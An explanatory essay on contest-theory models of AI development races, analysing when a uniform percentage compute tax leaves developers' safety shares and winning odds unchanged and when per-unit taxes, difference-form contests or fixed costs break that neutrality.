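# How uniform compute taxes affect safety choices in AI development races

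## The race, the tax and the claim that nothing changes but the date

An AI development race is a contest among companies or states to be the first to build an AI system far more capable than anything their rivals have. Much of what a developer buys is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, study and run AI models. A tax on compute makes progress more expensive and so, presumably, slower. Some people want the tax for that reason. According to Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, which opposes the tax, some supporters hope to slow job losses and other disruption by making computing more expensive.

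One argument holds that a uniform compute tax slows the race without making developers any more careful. If the tax raises every developer's costs equally, everyone finishes later, nobody gains ground on anyone else, and each developer has the same reason to skimp on safety as before. This result, called neutrality here, holds in some models of the race and fails in others. Whether it holds can depend on details that are easy to miss, such as whether "equally" means the same percentage or the same dollar amount.

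### Why a developer in a race cuts precautions

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes time that a lab could spend improving it, and safety experiments use chips that could be training the next model. The lab that finishes first may gain a dominant market position, but if haste ends in disaster, everyone bears the losses. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), an early formal model of such a race, teams skimp on safety for these reasons. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that when a firm cuts safety to improve its odds, it encourages its competitors to do the same, which produces a race to the bottom.

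People in the industry describe their position in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Axios ran the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer mutual restraint.

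The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. A lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner, but if there are three labs, it takes into account only a third of the hazard that its speed adds.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a competitor's position in the race affects how much risk it takes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and earned more immediately, but it added to the risk faced by the player who chose it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Participants chose it more often when they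 had fallen behind and less often when they were ahead. The finding comes from exploratory analysis, and the risk was private, so it is weak evidence about how a developer would treat a catastrophe that everyone shares. It is consistent with the idea that competitors respond to relative position, which neutrality depends on.

Models of the race usually represent a developer's caution as a safety share, the fraction of its capability or compute that it gives up for precautions. All the developers' safety shares together determine the disaster probability, the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. Economists predict these choices by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing only its own.

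In an invented example, two developers each have enough compute for 100 units of capability. Each gives up a share of that capability for safety, and the remainder is its performance. A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of both. The probability that the winner's system is safe equals the share the winner gave up. Each developer values winning with a safe system at 100 and every other outcome at zero.

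Suppose both developers set the safety share at 90 per cent. Each has 10 units of performance, an even chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance that a win would be safe, so each has an expected payoff of 45. If one cuts its share to 80 per cent, it has 20 units against 10 and wins two times in three. Its expected payoff rises to about 53 and its rival's drops to 30, which gives the rival a reason to cut as well. They stop cutting when both reach the equilibrium safety choice of two-thirds, where each expects 33.3. A developer that moved alone from there would expect 32.7 at 60 per cent or 32.1 at 75 per cent, so both stay. Both would have preferred to remain at 90 per cent, and the probability of disaster has risen from 10 per cent to 33 per cent.

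### How the tax enters a developer's costs

The developers in the example already have their compute. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers that must buy it. Each developer chooses how many units to buy at a given price and how to split them between safety and performance, and the cost is subtracted from its expected winnings. A compute tax raises that price. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), higher development costs may reduce investment in research and slow innovation.

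A uniform tax applies to every developer on the same terms. If it covers all compute, it also raises the cost of safety experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Many proposals are deliberately selective. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel call for a tax credit for safety research, which would make safety work cheaper relative to capability work. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a progressive tax on the compute companies use for research and development. The neutrality argument does not apply to either proposal.

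"The same terms" could still mean two different taxes. Suppose developer A pays $1 for a unit of compute, while developer B pays $2 because its electricity is more expensive and its chip contract is worse.

- **Equal percentage:** a 50 per cent tax raises the two costs to $1.50 and $3, so A still pays half of what B pays.
- **Equal amount:** a tax of $1 per unit raises them to $2 and $3, so A now pays two-thirds of what B pays.

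The equal amount has shifted the developers' relative costs before either has reacted. If A and B had started with the same costs, the two taxes could have had the same effects.

### The argument in four steps

With an equal percentage in mind, the case for neutrality runs as follows.

1. The tax raises every developer's cost of capability in the same proportion.
2. Each developer therefore buys less capability, again in the same proportion.
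3. Relative positions stay as they were. Level rivals are still level, and a developer with twice its rival's capability still has twice as much.
4. The gain from cutting a corner depends on relative position, so it stays the same too, and each developer makes the safety choice it made before.

Suppose the tax doubles the price of compute in the invented race, while each developer's budget stays the same. Each developer now has 50 units of capability instead of 100. If both have safety shares of 90 per cent, each has 5 units of performance. A developer that cuts its share to 80 per cent has 10 units against 5 and wins two times in three, the same odds as with 20 against 10 before the tax. The odds are also unchanged for every other pair of safety shares, so the developers again settle at shares of two-thirds. If half the compute means half the speed, the winner takes twice as long.

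A developer deciding whether to cut safety weighs the gain from the cut against the higher chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. To conclude that the tax leaves the safety choice unchanged, we therefore need to know that it changes neither the gain, the value of the prize, nor the extra risk that a given cut creates. The example assumes the last two, since the prize is always 100 and the risk depends only on the safety share. A real tax might change either.

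The argument has no obvious author, but it is implied by models in which relative capability decides the race and the tax cannot change relative capability. Gan comes close to making it in a remark about pacing. In Gan's contest only the differences between arrival dates matter, so if every lab arrived a month earlier, no lab's odds of winning would change. Gan also notes that a common rule preserves these differences if all labs comply equally. But Gan is discussing a rule on research, not a tax, and the model holds each lab's safety effort constant. For the tax to be neutral, it must leave both the odds and labs' preferred precautions unchanged, and a model that does not let labs choose their precautions cannot establish the second condition.

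At least one published result counts against the claim in its fully general form. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence. More resources per firm always bring the expected arrival forward, but their effect on "conditional doom risk" changes sign at a critical market size. If a uniform tax works like a cut in every firm's resources, then in this model it delays arrival and may raise or lower that risk.

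### Three things "safety is unchanged" can mean

The claim that the tax leaves safety unchanged could mean that developers keep the same safety share, that they do the same absolute amount of safety work, or that the probability of disaster stays the same. In the invented race, the safety share is two-thirds before and after the tax. The amount of safety work falls by half, from about 67 units to 33. The disaster probability stays at one in three, but only because the example assumes it depends on the share.

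A lab can keep the same share of its compute for safety while the amount of safety compute changes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which the stock of compute doubles every six months, so a lab with a constant 5 per cent safety share has twice as much safety compute after half a year. A tax that shrinks the stock has the opposite effect, and the same share supports less safety work than it would have without the tax.

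Less safety work does not necessarily mean more danger, because the system is also less capable. The effect depends on how much harder safety gets as capability rises. In Jensen and colleagues' model of this, a developer's safety level is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. Those odds rise with its safety compute and may fall as its system's performance rises. In their illustrative case, performance grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it, and safety grows with the square root of safety compute if performance stays constant. Suppose a developer starts with odds of four to one, an 80 per cent chance of no disaster, and then halves both kinds of compute, which leaves the safety share unchanged.

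| Effect of 1 per cent more performance on the odds of safety | Chance of no disaster after halving all compute |
|---|---|
| None | 74 per cent |
| 1 per cent lower | 80 per cent |
| 2 per cent lower | 85 per cent |

These percentages come from the formula and assume that the developer's behaviour stays fixed. A developer that could see its risk changing in this way would probably adjust its safety share. Neutrality is a claim about the developer's choices, usually its choice of safety share. A government considering the tax presumably cares more about the probability of disaster, which it can work out from the safety share only if it knows how safety work affects risk.

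### More careful, or merely later

Delay could lower the disaster probability even if no developer became more careful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI systems, that rises at a constant rate with calendar time. Danger starts when the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, and the danger then increases or stays the same as the gap widens. If firms advance more slowly, the threshold has more time to rise relative to their capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related case for limiting the output of AI chips, which would raise the price of compute and might let safety "catch up". Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk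 of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

Someone who accepts neutrality, and so believes the tax leaves every developer's safety share unchanged, could still want the tax for the direct benefit of the extra months.

Delay alone could greatly change the probability of catastrophe. In Gan's calculations for three labs, each lab puts 5 per cent of its compute into safety whether or not the labs race. When they race, they pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the passage takes 69 months and the probability is about 6 per cent. The scenario is illustrative and the rule is drastic, cutting capability research from 50 per cent of compute to 0.06 per cent, so these figures are not a forecast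 of what a tax would do. The benefit also depends on labs learning about safety over time. Without that learning, slower development in Gan's model only prolongs the exposure to dangerous systems and raises the probability of catastrophe.

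## A simple model in which the tax changes only speed

The tax was neutral in the invented race partly because of the assumption that each developer's budget stayed the same when the tax doubled the price of compute. Real developers choose their budgets, and they might respond to a tax by spending less, or by spending more to avoid falling behind. A proof of neutrality therefore needs a model in which each developer chooses both how much capability to buy and how much of it to give up for safety.

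### The rules of the race

Each developer buys an amount of capability, x. A unit costs c before tax and c(1 + t) after tax, so t = 0.25 adds 25 per cent to every developer's unit cost. The other rules are the same as in the invented race. A developer that gives up a share s of its capability for safety has performance p = (1 − s)x, and its chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance.

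A safe win, which has probability sq, earns a prize V, and every other outcome is worth zero. Nobody gets back what it spent, so a developer's expected profit is

sqV − c(1 + t)x

and it chooses x and s, at the same time as its rivals, to make this as large as possible.

Without the safety share, this is the contest that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Tullock's contestants compete for a prize by spending money, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. Economists use the term "contest success function" for a formula that turns everyone's performance into chances of winning. As Cornes and Hartley explain in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (2001), Tullock mainly wanted to know how much of a monopoly's profits firms would spend fighting over the monopoly. Others have since applied the model to patent races, armed conflict and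 bids to host the Olympic Games. In the original game with two contestants, each spends a quarter of the prize and expects a profit of another quarter, as Chowdhury and Sheremeta show in *Strategically Equivalent Contests* (2013).

### Finding the equilibrium

Consider a developer that has already bought its capability and has only its safety share left to choose. If it raises s by a small amount d, the chance that a win is safe grows by the fraction d/s, and its performance shrinks by the fraction d/(1 − s). Losing 1 per cent of its performance does not cost it a full 1 per cent of its chance of winning, because its own performance is part of the total. The total shrinks by q per cent, so the chance of winning falls by only (1 − q) per cent. At the best safety share the gain equals the loss:

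1/s = (1 − q)/(1 − s), and so s = 1/(2 − q).

Neither the cost of capability nor the tax appears in this formula, so in this model a tax can change a developer's safety share only by changing its chance of winning. Likely winners are also more careful than unlikely ones. The safety share would be nearly 100% for a developer almost certain to win and about 50% for one with almost no chance.

With n identical developers, each wins with probability 1/n, and the safety share is

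s = n/(2n − 1).

Two developers choose a safety level of two-thirds, as they did with fixed budgets. Three choose 60 per cent and ten choose about 53 per cent, so the disaster probability rises from 33 per cent towards 50 per cent as the number of developers grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. According to Gan's summary, they find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

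The amount of capability comes from a similar comparison. Buying 1 per cent more capability adds 1 per cent to the developer's bill and raises its chance of winning, and hence its expected winnings sqV, by (1 − q) per cent. The developer stops buying when the two are worth the same:

c(1 + t)x = (1 − q)sqV.

The left side is total spending, including tax, and the right side contains neither the unit cost nor the tax. If the unit cost doubles, the developer buys half as much and spends the same amount. With two identical developers, each spends V/6 and buys x = V/(6c(1 + t)).

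Suppose the prize is 120 and a unit of capability costs 1 before tax.

| | No tax | 25 per cent tax | 100 per cent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability each developer buys | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Safety share | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Performance of each | 6.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Spending by each, including tax | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tax paid by each | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Chance of winning | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Disaster probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
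| Expected profit of each | 20 | 20 | 20 |

These figures fit Tullock's original result. A prize of 120 that the winner collects only two-thirds of the time is worth 80 on average. Each developer spends a quarter of that, or 20, and expects to keep another 20.

The comparisons above rule out only small changes of plan, but large changes would not raise expected profit either. With no tax, a developer that bought 30 units and then chose the best safety share for its new position would expect a profit of about 18.3, and one that bought 10 units would expect about 17. Each level of performance has one best safety share, and if the developer uses that share, its profit has a single peak.

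If the time to finish is inversely proportional to performance, the 25 per cent tax makes the race 25 per cent longer.

### Why the tax drops out

The calculation finds neutrality in one example. A substitution proves it for a much larger family of races, without finding the equilibrium at all.

Count each developer's purchases in money instead of capability. Let m = c(1 + t)x be a developer's total spending, including tax. This money buys m/(c(1 + t)) units of capability, so the developer's performance is

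p = (1 − s)m/(c(1 + t)).

Every developer's performance has the same factor 1 + t in the denominator, and so does the total, so the factor cancels when one is divided by the other. The chance of winning then depends only on what each developer spends, what share each gives up for safety and what each paid for a unit before the tax. Expected profit is sqV − m, which does not depend on t. Developers that choose m and s therefore have the same options and payoffs at every tax rate, so they have the same equilibria. The tax changes only how much capability the money buys. For example, spending 20 buys 16 units instead of 20.

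In this model, every developer cuts its purchases in the same proportion because each finds it best to keep its spending constant, given that the others do the same. The informal argument assumed these proportional cuts without deriving them.

The same trick is standard in contest theory. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) uses it to convert a contest with any unit cost into one with a unit cost of 1. It works because multiplying everyone's performance by the same number doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, a property called homogeneity of degree zero. Corchón writes in *The theory of contests* that this property makes the chance of winning "independent of units of measurement", so it is the same whether investments are measured in euros or dollars. A uniform percentage tax is a change of units in this sense, because a dollar that bought one unit of capability before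 the tax now buys four-fifths of a unit for everyone.

Another way to see the result is to divide the expected profit by 1 + t, which gives sqV/(1 + t) − cx. Corchón points out that rescaling a contestant's payoffs does not affect the Nash equilibria. The taxed race therefore has the same equilibrium choices of capability and safety as an untaxed race with a smaller prize, here 96 instead of 120, although profits stay at 20 under the tax and would fall to 16 with the smaller prize. Neutrality therefore means that the size of the prize does not affect the odds or the safety shares.

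Other work in contest theory has similar results about prize size. *Dividing the Spoils* (2026) analyses contests between teams that fight several battles, and finds that the odds in a battle depend only on the ratio of the two sides' stakes. The argument requires homogeneity of degree zero and some technical conditions that guarantee an equilibrium, but not Tullock's formula. None of these contestants chooses how careful to be, so the results cover only the odds, and the substitution extends neutrality to the safety share.

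Because the substitution leaves the whole game unchanged, several features of the simple model turn out not to matter for neutrality.

The model assumes that a disaster costs developers only the prize. Suppose it also costs every developer 120, whoever causes it. With two identical developers, this added loss raises the safety share from two-thirds to 80 per cent, and each spends 24. Because the loss is a fixed sum of money, the safety share still does not depend on the tax rate.

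A uniform percentage tax would also leave spending and odds unchanged if losers didn't repay their debts. Chowdhury and Sheremeta discuss a "limited liability" contest, in which a contestant that has borrowed to pay for its research goes bankrupt if it loses and repays nothing. This changes how much contestants spend, and would do so in a race, but the tax would not change their spending further because the repayments are also in money.

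The contest can also be more decisive than Tullock's simplest version. A common variant raises each contestant's performance to a power before comparing them, and a higher power gives the leader better odds. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, show that when the power is above 2 there is an equilibrium in which contestants randomise how much they spend. The substitution also covers that case, because developers that randomise over amounts of money face the same odds with or without the tax.

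In this model no tax is high enough to stop the race. With a tax of 900 per cent, each developer buys 2 units of capability, still spends 20 and still gives up two-thirds for safety. If everyone bought nothing, any one developer could win outright with the smallest possible purchase, so there is always a reason to buy a little. The odds of winning therefore have to jump at the point where everyone's effort is zero, which Corchón treats as a drawback of homogeneity. The model is plausible over a moderate range of taxes but not at the extreme, where two developers with almost no compute would race as hard as two with enormous data centres.

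### Unequal developers and rising costs

The substitution allows developers to have different pre-tax costs. As in the earlier example, let A pay 1 per unit of compute and B pay 2, and let the prize again be 120. The model then has the following equilibrium.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, no tax | 20.4 | 8.6 |
| Capability, 25 per cent tax | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Spending, with or without the tax | 20.4 | 17.3 |
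| Safety share, with or without the tax | 73 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Chance of winning, with or without the tax | 63 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Expected profit, with or without the tax | 34.2 | 10.3 |

The weaker developer, B, takes more risk, which fits the experiment in which participants chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind. A tax that helped B catch up would make B more careful and A less careful, but a tax that applies the same percentage to both would not change how careful either one is.

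The tax also doesn't change which developers enter the race. Cornes and Hartley show that Tullock's contest with unequal contestants and constant unit costs has exactly one equilibrium, in which contestants whose costs are too high stay out. The safety model has a similar cut-off. If two developers each pay 1 per unit, a third will enter only if its unit cost is below 2.25. A 25 per cent tax raises both the cut-off, to about 2.81, and the third developer's cost by the same proportion, so a developer that would enter without the tax still enters with it.

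Unit costs may rise as a developer buys more, because the cheapest electricity and the best sites go first. The tax is still neutral if total cost rises as a power of capability, with the same power for everyone. Suppose buying x units of capability costs (1 + t)x². With two identical developers and a prize of 120, each spends 10 and expects a profit of 30, whatever the tax. A 25 per cent tax reduces capability from 3.16 units to 2.83, a drop of about 11 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when unit costs are constant. The delay is smaller because developers that cut back give up their most expensive units. Every developer still shrinks by the same factor, so the odds don't change.

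*Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) calculates what fraction of the prize identical contestants use up competing for it. If each unit of effort costs the same, doubling that cost halves effort and leaves the fraction unchanged. With more general costs, the fraction depends on the elasticity of cost, meaning the percentage by which total cost rises when effort rises by 1 per cent. A power is the convenient case because its elasticity is the same at every scale. For most other curves the elasticity varies, so a tax that reduces everyone's purchases also changes how much they spend and how much profit they make.

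Even then, identical developers would keep their safety share. The formula s = 1/(2 − q) describes a developer that has already bought its capability, so it holds for any cost curve, and identical developers have equal chances of winning in a symmetric equilibrium. A government that cared only about safety could therefore worry less about the shape of the cost curve than a developer that cared about its profits, although the shape does matter for safety when developers are unequal.

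If the powers differ between developers, for example, the tax changes their odds of winning. Suppose A's total cost rises in proportion to capability and B's rises with the square of capability. At unchanged spending, a 25 per cent tax reduces A's capability by 20 per cent and B's by about 11 per cent, so B gains relative to A. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) encounters the same issue when it converts a contest with any reward into one with a reward of 1. The conversion adjusts each contestant's efficiency by the reward raised to that contestant's own power, so it affects all contestants equally only if their powers are equal.

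*Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (2026) adds that homogeneity has to hold all the way from effort to odds, not just from final outputs to odds. Even when the odds depend on the ratio of the contestants' final outputs, output may be some arbitrary curved function of effort. Shrinking everyone's effort by the same factor can then change the ratio of outputs, in which case the size of the prize can affect who wins.

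An AI race could easily break this chain. For example, each developer's first 5 units of capability might go on data preparation and other basics that contribute nothing to its performance. In the example with unequal costs, A would then have 15.4 useful units before the tax and B would have 3.6, a ratio of a little over four to one. If both kept their spending constant, the 25 per cent tax would leave them with 11.4 and 1.9, or nearly six to one. The tax therefore increases the leader's relative advantage, even though it is still a uniform percentage and only relative performance decides the race.

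### Taxing contests that waste money

Economists have studied taxes on contests mainly in the case of rent-seeking, or spending money to capture wealth instead of creating it, as when firms lobby for a monopoly. In *Taxation of Rent-Seeking Activities* (1997), Glazer and Konrad consider taxes on firms' profits and on their rent-seeking spending. In one version of their contest, the highest bidder takes the prize. In the other, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in Tullock's model. They find conditions under which a tax raises revenue without reducing rent-seeking effort or the firms' profits.

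In the worked example, a 25 per cent tax raises 8 in total for the government and leaves each developer's profit unchanged at 20. The revenue comes from money the developers would otherwise have spent on compute to cancel out each other's purchases. They now buy 32 units between them instead of 40. Developers in this model therefore have no reason to oppose the tax. If developers who understand their own business well do oppose one, at least one of the model's assumptions is probably wrong about them.

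Whether the missing 8 units are a loss to anyone else depends on what the race produces. Corchón distinguishes contests that create nothing of value from contests such as research and development. A planner concerned with social welfare would stop many of the first kind and might subsidise many of the second. In the simple model, the AI race is like the first kind, because the winner's prize is the same however capable its system is.

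Sela and Minchuk (2021), in *Subsidy and Taxation in All-Pay Auctions under Incomplete Information*, obtain a neutrality result in a rather different contest. Each contestant privately knows how much it values winning, each bears the cost of its own effort, and the greatest effort wins for certain. The organiser cannot tell the contestants apart, so it has to tax them all at the same rate, which multiplies everyone's cost of effort by the same number. Each contestant then cuts its effort until its cost, including tax, is what it was before the tax. The contestant that values winning most still wins, and every contestant's expected payoff is unchanged.

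This holds for cost curves of any shape, provided that all contestants share the same curve. The ratio-based model is less general when developers are unequal. When the contestant who makes the greatest effort is certain to win, only the ranking matters, and a tax can change the gaps between contestants without changing their order. Neutrality also does not require developers to know each other's strengths. But Sela and Minchuk's contestants make no safety choice, so their result supports the part of the argument about odds and profits but does not address precautions.

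### What the proof assumes

In the substitution, everything that matters to a developer is either a sum of money, which the tax doesn't change, or a ratio, in which the tax cancels out. If some part of the race is measured in fixed units of capability or time, the factor 1 + t can reappear in the game. The proof relies on six assumptions.

- The tax adds the same percentage to every developer's cost. Otherwise the developers' factors of 1 + t differ and do not cancel.
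- The contest has the ratio form, so that only relative performance affects the odds. Corchón notes that in a difference-form contest, where the gap between contestants matters, the odds change when someone counts the spending in cents instead of dollars.
- The chance that a system is safe depends on the share of capability given up, and not on the amount. A developer that gives up two-thirds of 16 units is exactly as safe as one that gives up two-thirds of 20.
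- The prize is exogenous, meaning that its size does not depend on the tax or on what developers do. A winner earns 120 whether it got there with 20 units or 10.
- There are no fixed costs in units of capability. A fixed bill in untaxed dollars would be harmless, because it would be the same before and after the tax. But if every entrant had to buy a minimum amount of compute that added nothing to its performance, the tax would make that minimum more expensive, and some developers might leave.
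- There is no clock. Developers are as happy to win late as early, safety research makes no progress while they race, and nobody outside the taxed group is catching up. The model's developers simply do not care how long the race takes, which is why a tax that lengthens it can leave all their choices unchanged.

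## Equal percentages, equal amounts and how the winner is determined

The proof assumes that the tax raises all developers' costs by the same percentage and that their chances of winning depend only on the ratio of their performance. If either assumption fails, a uniform tax can change the developers' relative positions.

### A percentage or an amount

Take developers A and B again, with unit costs of 1 and 2, and leave safety aside for the moment. Each one's chance of winning is its share of total capability. An extra unit raises a developer's chance in proportion to its rival's capability, and each developer buys until that gain is worth only what the unit costs. A, whose costs are half of B's, therefore ends up with twice B's capability and wins two times in three. (With a safety choice in the model, A won only 63 per cent of the time, because B recovered some ground by taking more risk.)

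| Tax | A's unit cost | B's unit cost | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 66.7 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 1.25 | 2.50 | 66.7 per cent |
| 0.5 per unit | 1.50 | 2.50 | 62.5 per cent |
| 10 per unit | 11 | 12 | 52.2 per cent |

The tax of 0.5 per unit raises A's costs by 50 per cent and B's by 25 per cent. As the tax grows, the original difference in costs matters less, and the race approaches an even one.

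The pattern is the same with more developers. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) gives each contestant's equilibrium share in a ratio contest as 1 − v\*/v, where v is what winning is worth to that contestant and v\* is a threshold common to all. Here v is the prize divided by the developer's unit cost. A percentage tax lowers v and v\* in the same proportion, so the shares don't change. For three developers with unit costs of 1, 2 and 2.5, the shares, which are their chances of winning, are 64, 27 and 9 per cent. A tax of 0.5 per unit changes them to 57, 29 and 14 per cent, so the weakest developer gains the most.

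When the two-developer model again includes the safety choice, the tax of 0.5 per unit lowers A's chance of winning from 63 to 59 per cent. A's safety share falls from 73 to 71 per cent, while B's rises from 62 to 63 per cent. The probability of disaster rises from 31.4 to 32.3 per cent because A cuts its safety share by more than B raises its own, and because A, which is still the more careful developer, wins less often. The effect is small, but the tax makes the race more dangerous by making it closer, even though both developers pay the same rate.

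Whether a tax per chip raises costs by equal percentages or equal amounts also depends on why the developers' costs differ. Suppose both developers pay 1 for a chip, but A gets twice as much capability from each chip because its algorithms are better. A tax of 0.25 per chip then raises both developers' cost of capability by 25 per cent. A fixed charge per chip is therefore neutral in the ratio contest if developers differ only in how well they use chips. If they differ in what they pay for chips, the charge helps the one that pays more.

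### Ratios and differences

Tullock's formula belongs to one of two families that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared. Suppose two contestants have capabilities x and y. In the ratio form, the odds between them are (x/y)ᵐ, with m = 1 in the simple model. In the difference form, the first contestant's chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−k(x − y))),

where k is the sensitivity of the contest, or how much each unit of lead counts.

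Suppose the leader has 60 units of capability and its rival has 50, and let k be 0.1 per unit.

| Leader's chance of winning | 60 against 50 | Each loses a fifth: 48 against 40 | Each loses 10 units: 50 against 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form | 54.5 per cent | 54.5 per cent | 55.6 per cent |
| Difference form | 73 per cent | 69 per cent | 73 per cent |

Cutting every developer's compute by 20% shrinks the lead from 10 units to 8, which matters only in the difference form, where the winner depends on the size of the lead. Taking 10 units from each developer preserves the lead but raises the ratio of the leader's compute to its rival's.

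*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both forms from more basic properties. The main one is that the outcome between any two contestants depends only on their own efforts. Combined with some milder conditions, this implies that a formula turns each contestant's effort into a score, and that a contestant's chance of winning is its score divided by the total. If the chances must stay the same when all efforts are multiplied by the same number, the score has to be a power of effort, which gives the ratio form. If they must stay the same when the same amount is added to all efforts, the score has to grow exponentially with effort, which gives the difference form. A percentage tax multiplies all efforts by the same number, so neutrality under such a tax is close to being the defining property of the ratio form.

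The two forms also differ in how luck combines with effort. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, survey models in which the best performance wins and performance depends on both effort and luck. Adding luck to effort gives the difference form, and multiplying effort by luck gives the ratio form, provided that the luck follows particular distributions. In the difference form, a tax shrinks the developers' capabilities but not the luck, so luck matters more, which helps the developer that is behind. In the ratio form, the effect of luck shrinks along with the capabilities.

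*New contest success functions* (2014) describes intermediate formulas, under which everyone's odds stay the same when efforts change partly by an equal percentage and partly by an equal amount. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) studies contests in which contestants receive some credit before making any effort. In Yu's example, three contestants each start with a credit of 1. If their efforts are 4, 2 and 0, the leader wins with probability 5/9, and if the efforts halve, the probability falls to 1/2.

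A head start that belongs to the leader has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer with 60 units also has an advantage worth 30, such as compute bought before the tax. It wins 64 per cent of the time against a rival with 50. After a 20 per cent cut leaves them with 48 and 40, it wins 66 per cent of the time, because the cut does not reduce its earlier advantage.

### Which form suits an AI race

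Hirshleifer's examples are mostly military. The ratio form suits a battle on open ground between fully informed armies whose weapons never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits a conflict with hiding places, poor information and a victor who tires, so that the weaker side keeps something even if it does not fight.

There is a good case for the ratio form in research. Jia and colleagues describe a result by Baye and Hoppe about firms that run independent trials and enter their best idea in a competition for a patent. If A runs 60 trials and B runs 50, each of the 110 trials is equally likely to produce the best idea, so A wins with probability 60/110. A tax that makes both firms run a fifth fewer trials does not change that probability.

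Other parts of the rivalry may look more like persuasion. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2016) uses difference forms to model contestants who spend resources to convince an audience. Such a model might fit better than a count of experiments if developers were competing mainly to convince a government to give one of them a decisive contract. Gan's contest over arrival dates also depends on differences.

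The difference form makes a fixed lead worth the same at any scale, which is awkward when the scale is large. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) quotes a later remark by Hirshleifer that 1,000 soldiers against 999 would have the same odds as 3 against 2. Similarly, a developer with 1,060 units would have the same odds against one with 1,050 as a developer with 60 would have against one with 50. This is a reason to distrust the difference form when capability changes a thousandfold, but a weaker reason to distrust it for a 25 per cent tax.

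Cubel and Sanchez-Pages also show that a contest can depend on differences and still be unaffected by proportional changes, if the differences are between logarithms of effort. Hirshleifer's difference form becomes the ratio form when the logarithm of capability replaces capability. The effect of a uniform compute tax therefore depends partly on how compute translates into whatever decides the race. Suppose the gap between two systems' scores decides it, and every doubling of compute adds 10 points. A tax that takes a fifth of each developer's compute lowers each score by about 3 points, so the gap stays the same and the tax is neutral. But if every extra unit of compute adds the same number of points, the same tax shrinks the gap by a fifth.

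Researchers can learn little from past contests about which form to use. Jia and colleagues report that the main forms are practically indistinguishable in data, partly because all of them are highly nonlinear and there is no agreed measure of how well each one fits. They cite a comparison that used the results of a whole baseball season and found very little difference between two of the forms. A race to build transformative AI would produce far fewer results than a baseball season.

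### What developers spend

In the 60-and-50 example, the fall in capability was assumed. When developers choose how much capability to buy, their response to the tax also differs between the two forms. Suppose two identical developers compete for a prize of 100, again with no safety choice, and x units of capability cost 0.1x² before tax.

| | Ratio form, no tax | Ratio form, 25 per cent tax | Difference form, no tax | Difference form, 25 per cent tax |
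|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of each | 11.2 | 10 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Spending by each, including tax | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| Expected profit of each | 37.5 | 37.5 | 34.4 | 37.5 |

In the ratio form, an extra unit of capability is worth more when everyone has less, so spending stays constant. In the difference form, an extra unit is worth the same to two evenly matched developers however much capability they both have. With costs of this shape, a 25 per cent tax cuts their spending by 20 per cent. They would welcome the tax, because each saves 3.1 and still wins half the time.

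This calculation requires an equilibrium in which both developers choose definite amounts, and the difference form may not have one. When the developers are nearly equal, a small lead brings a large gain, so a developer may want to slightly outbid its rival, or to give up and accept the small chance of winning that the formula still gives it. With quadratic costs, a definite equilibrium must exist if the prize times k² is less than about 20 times the cost coefficient. In the example, it is 10 times the coefficient before the tax and 8 times after, so an equilibrium exists in both cases.

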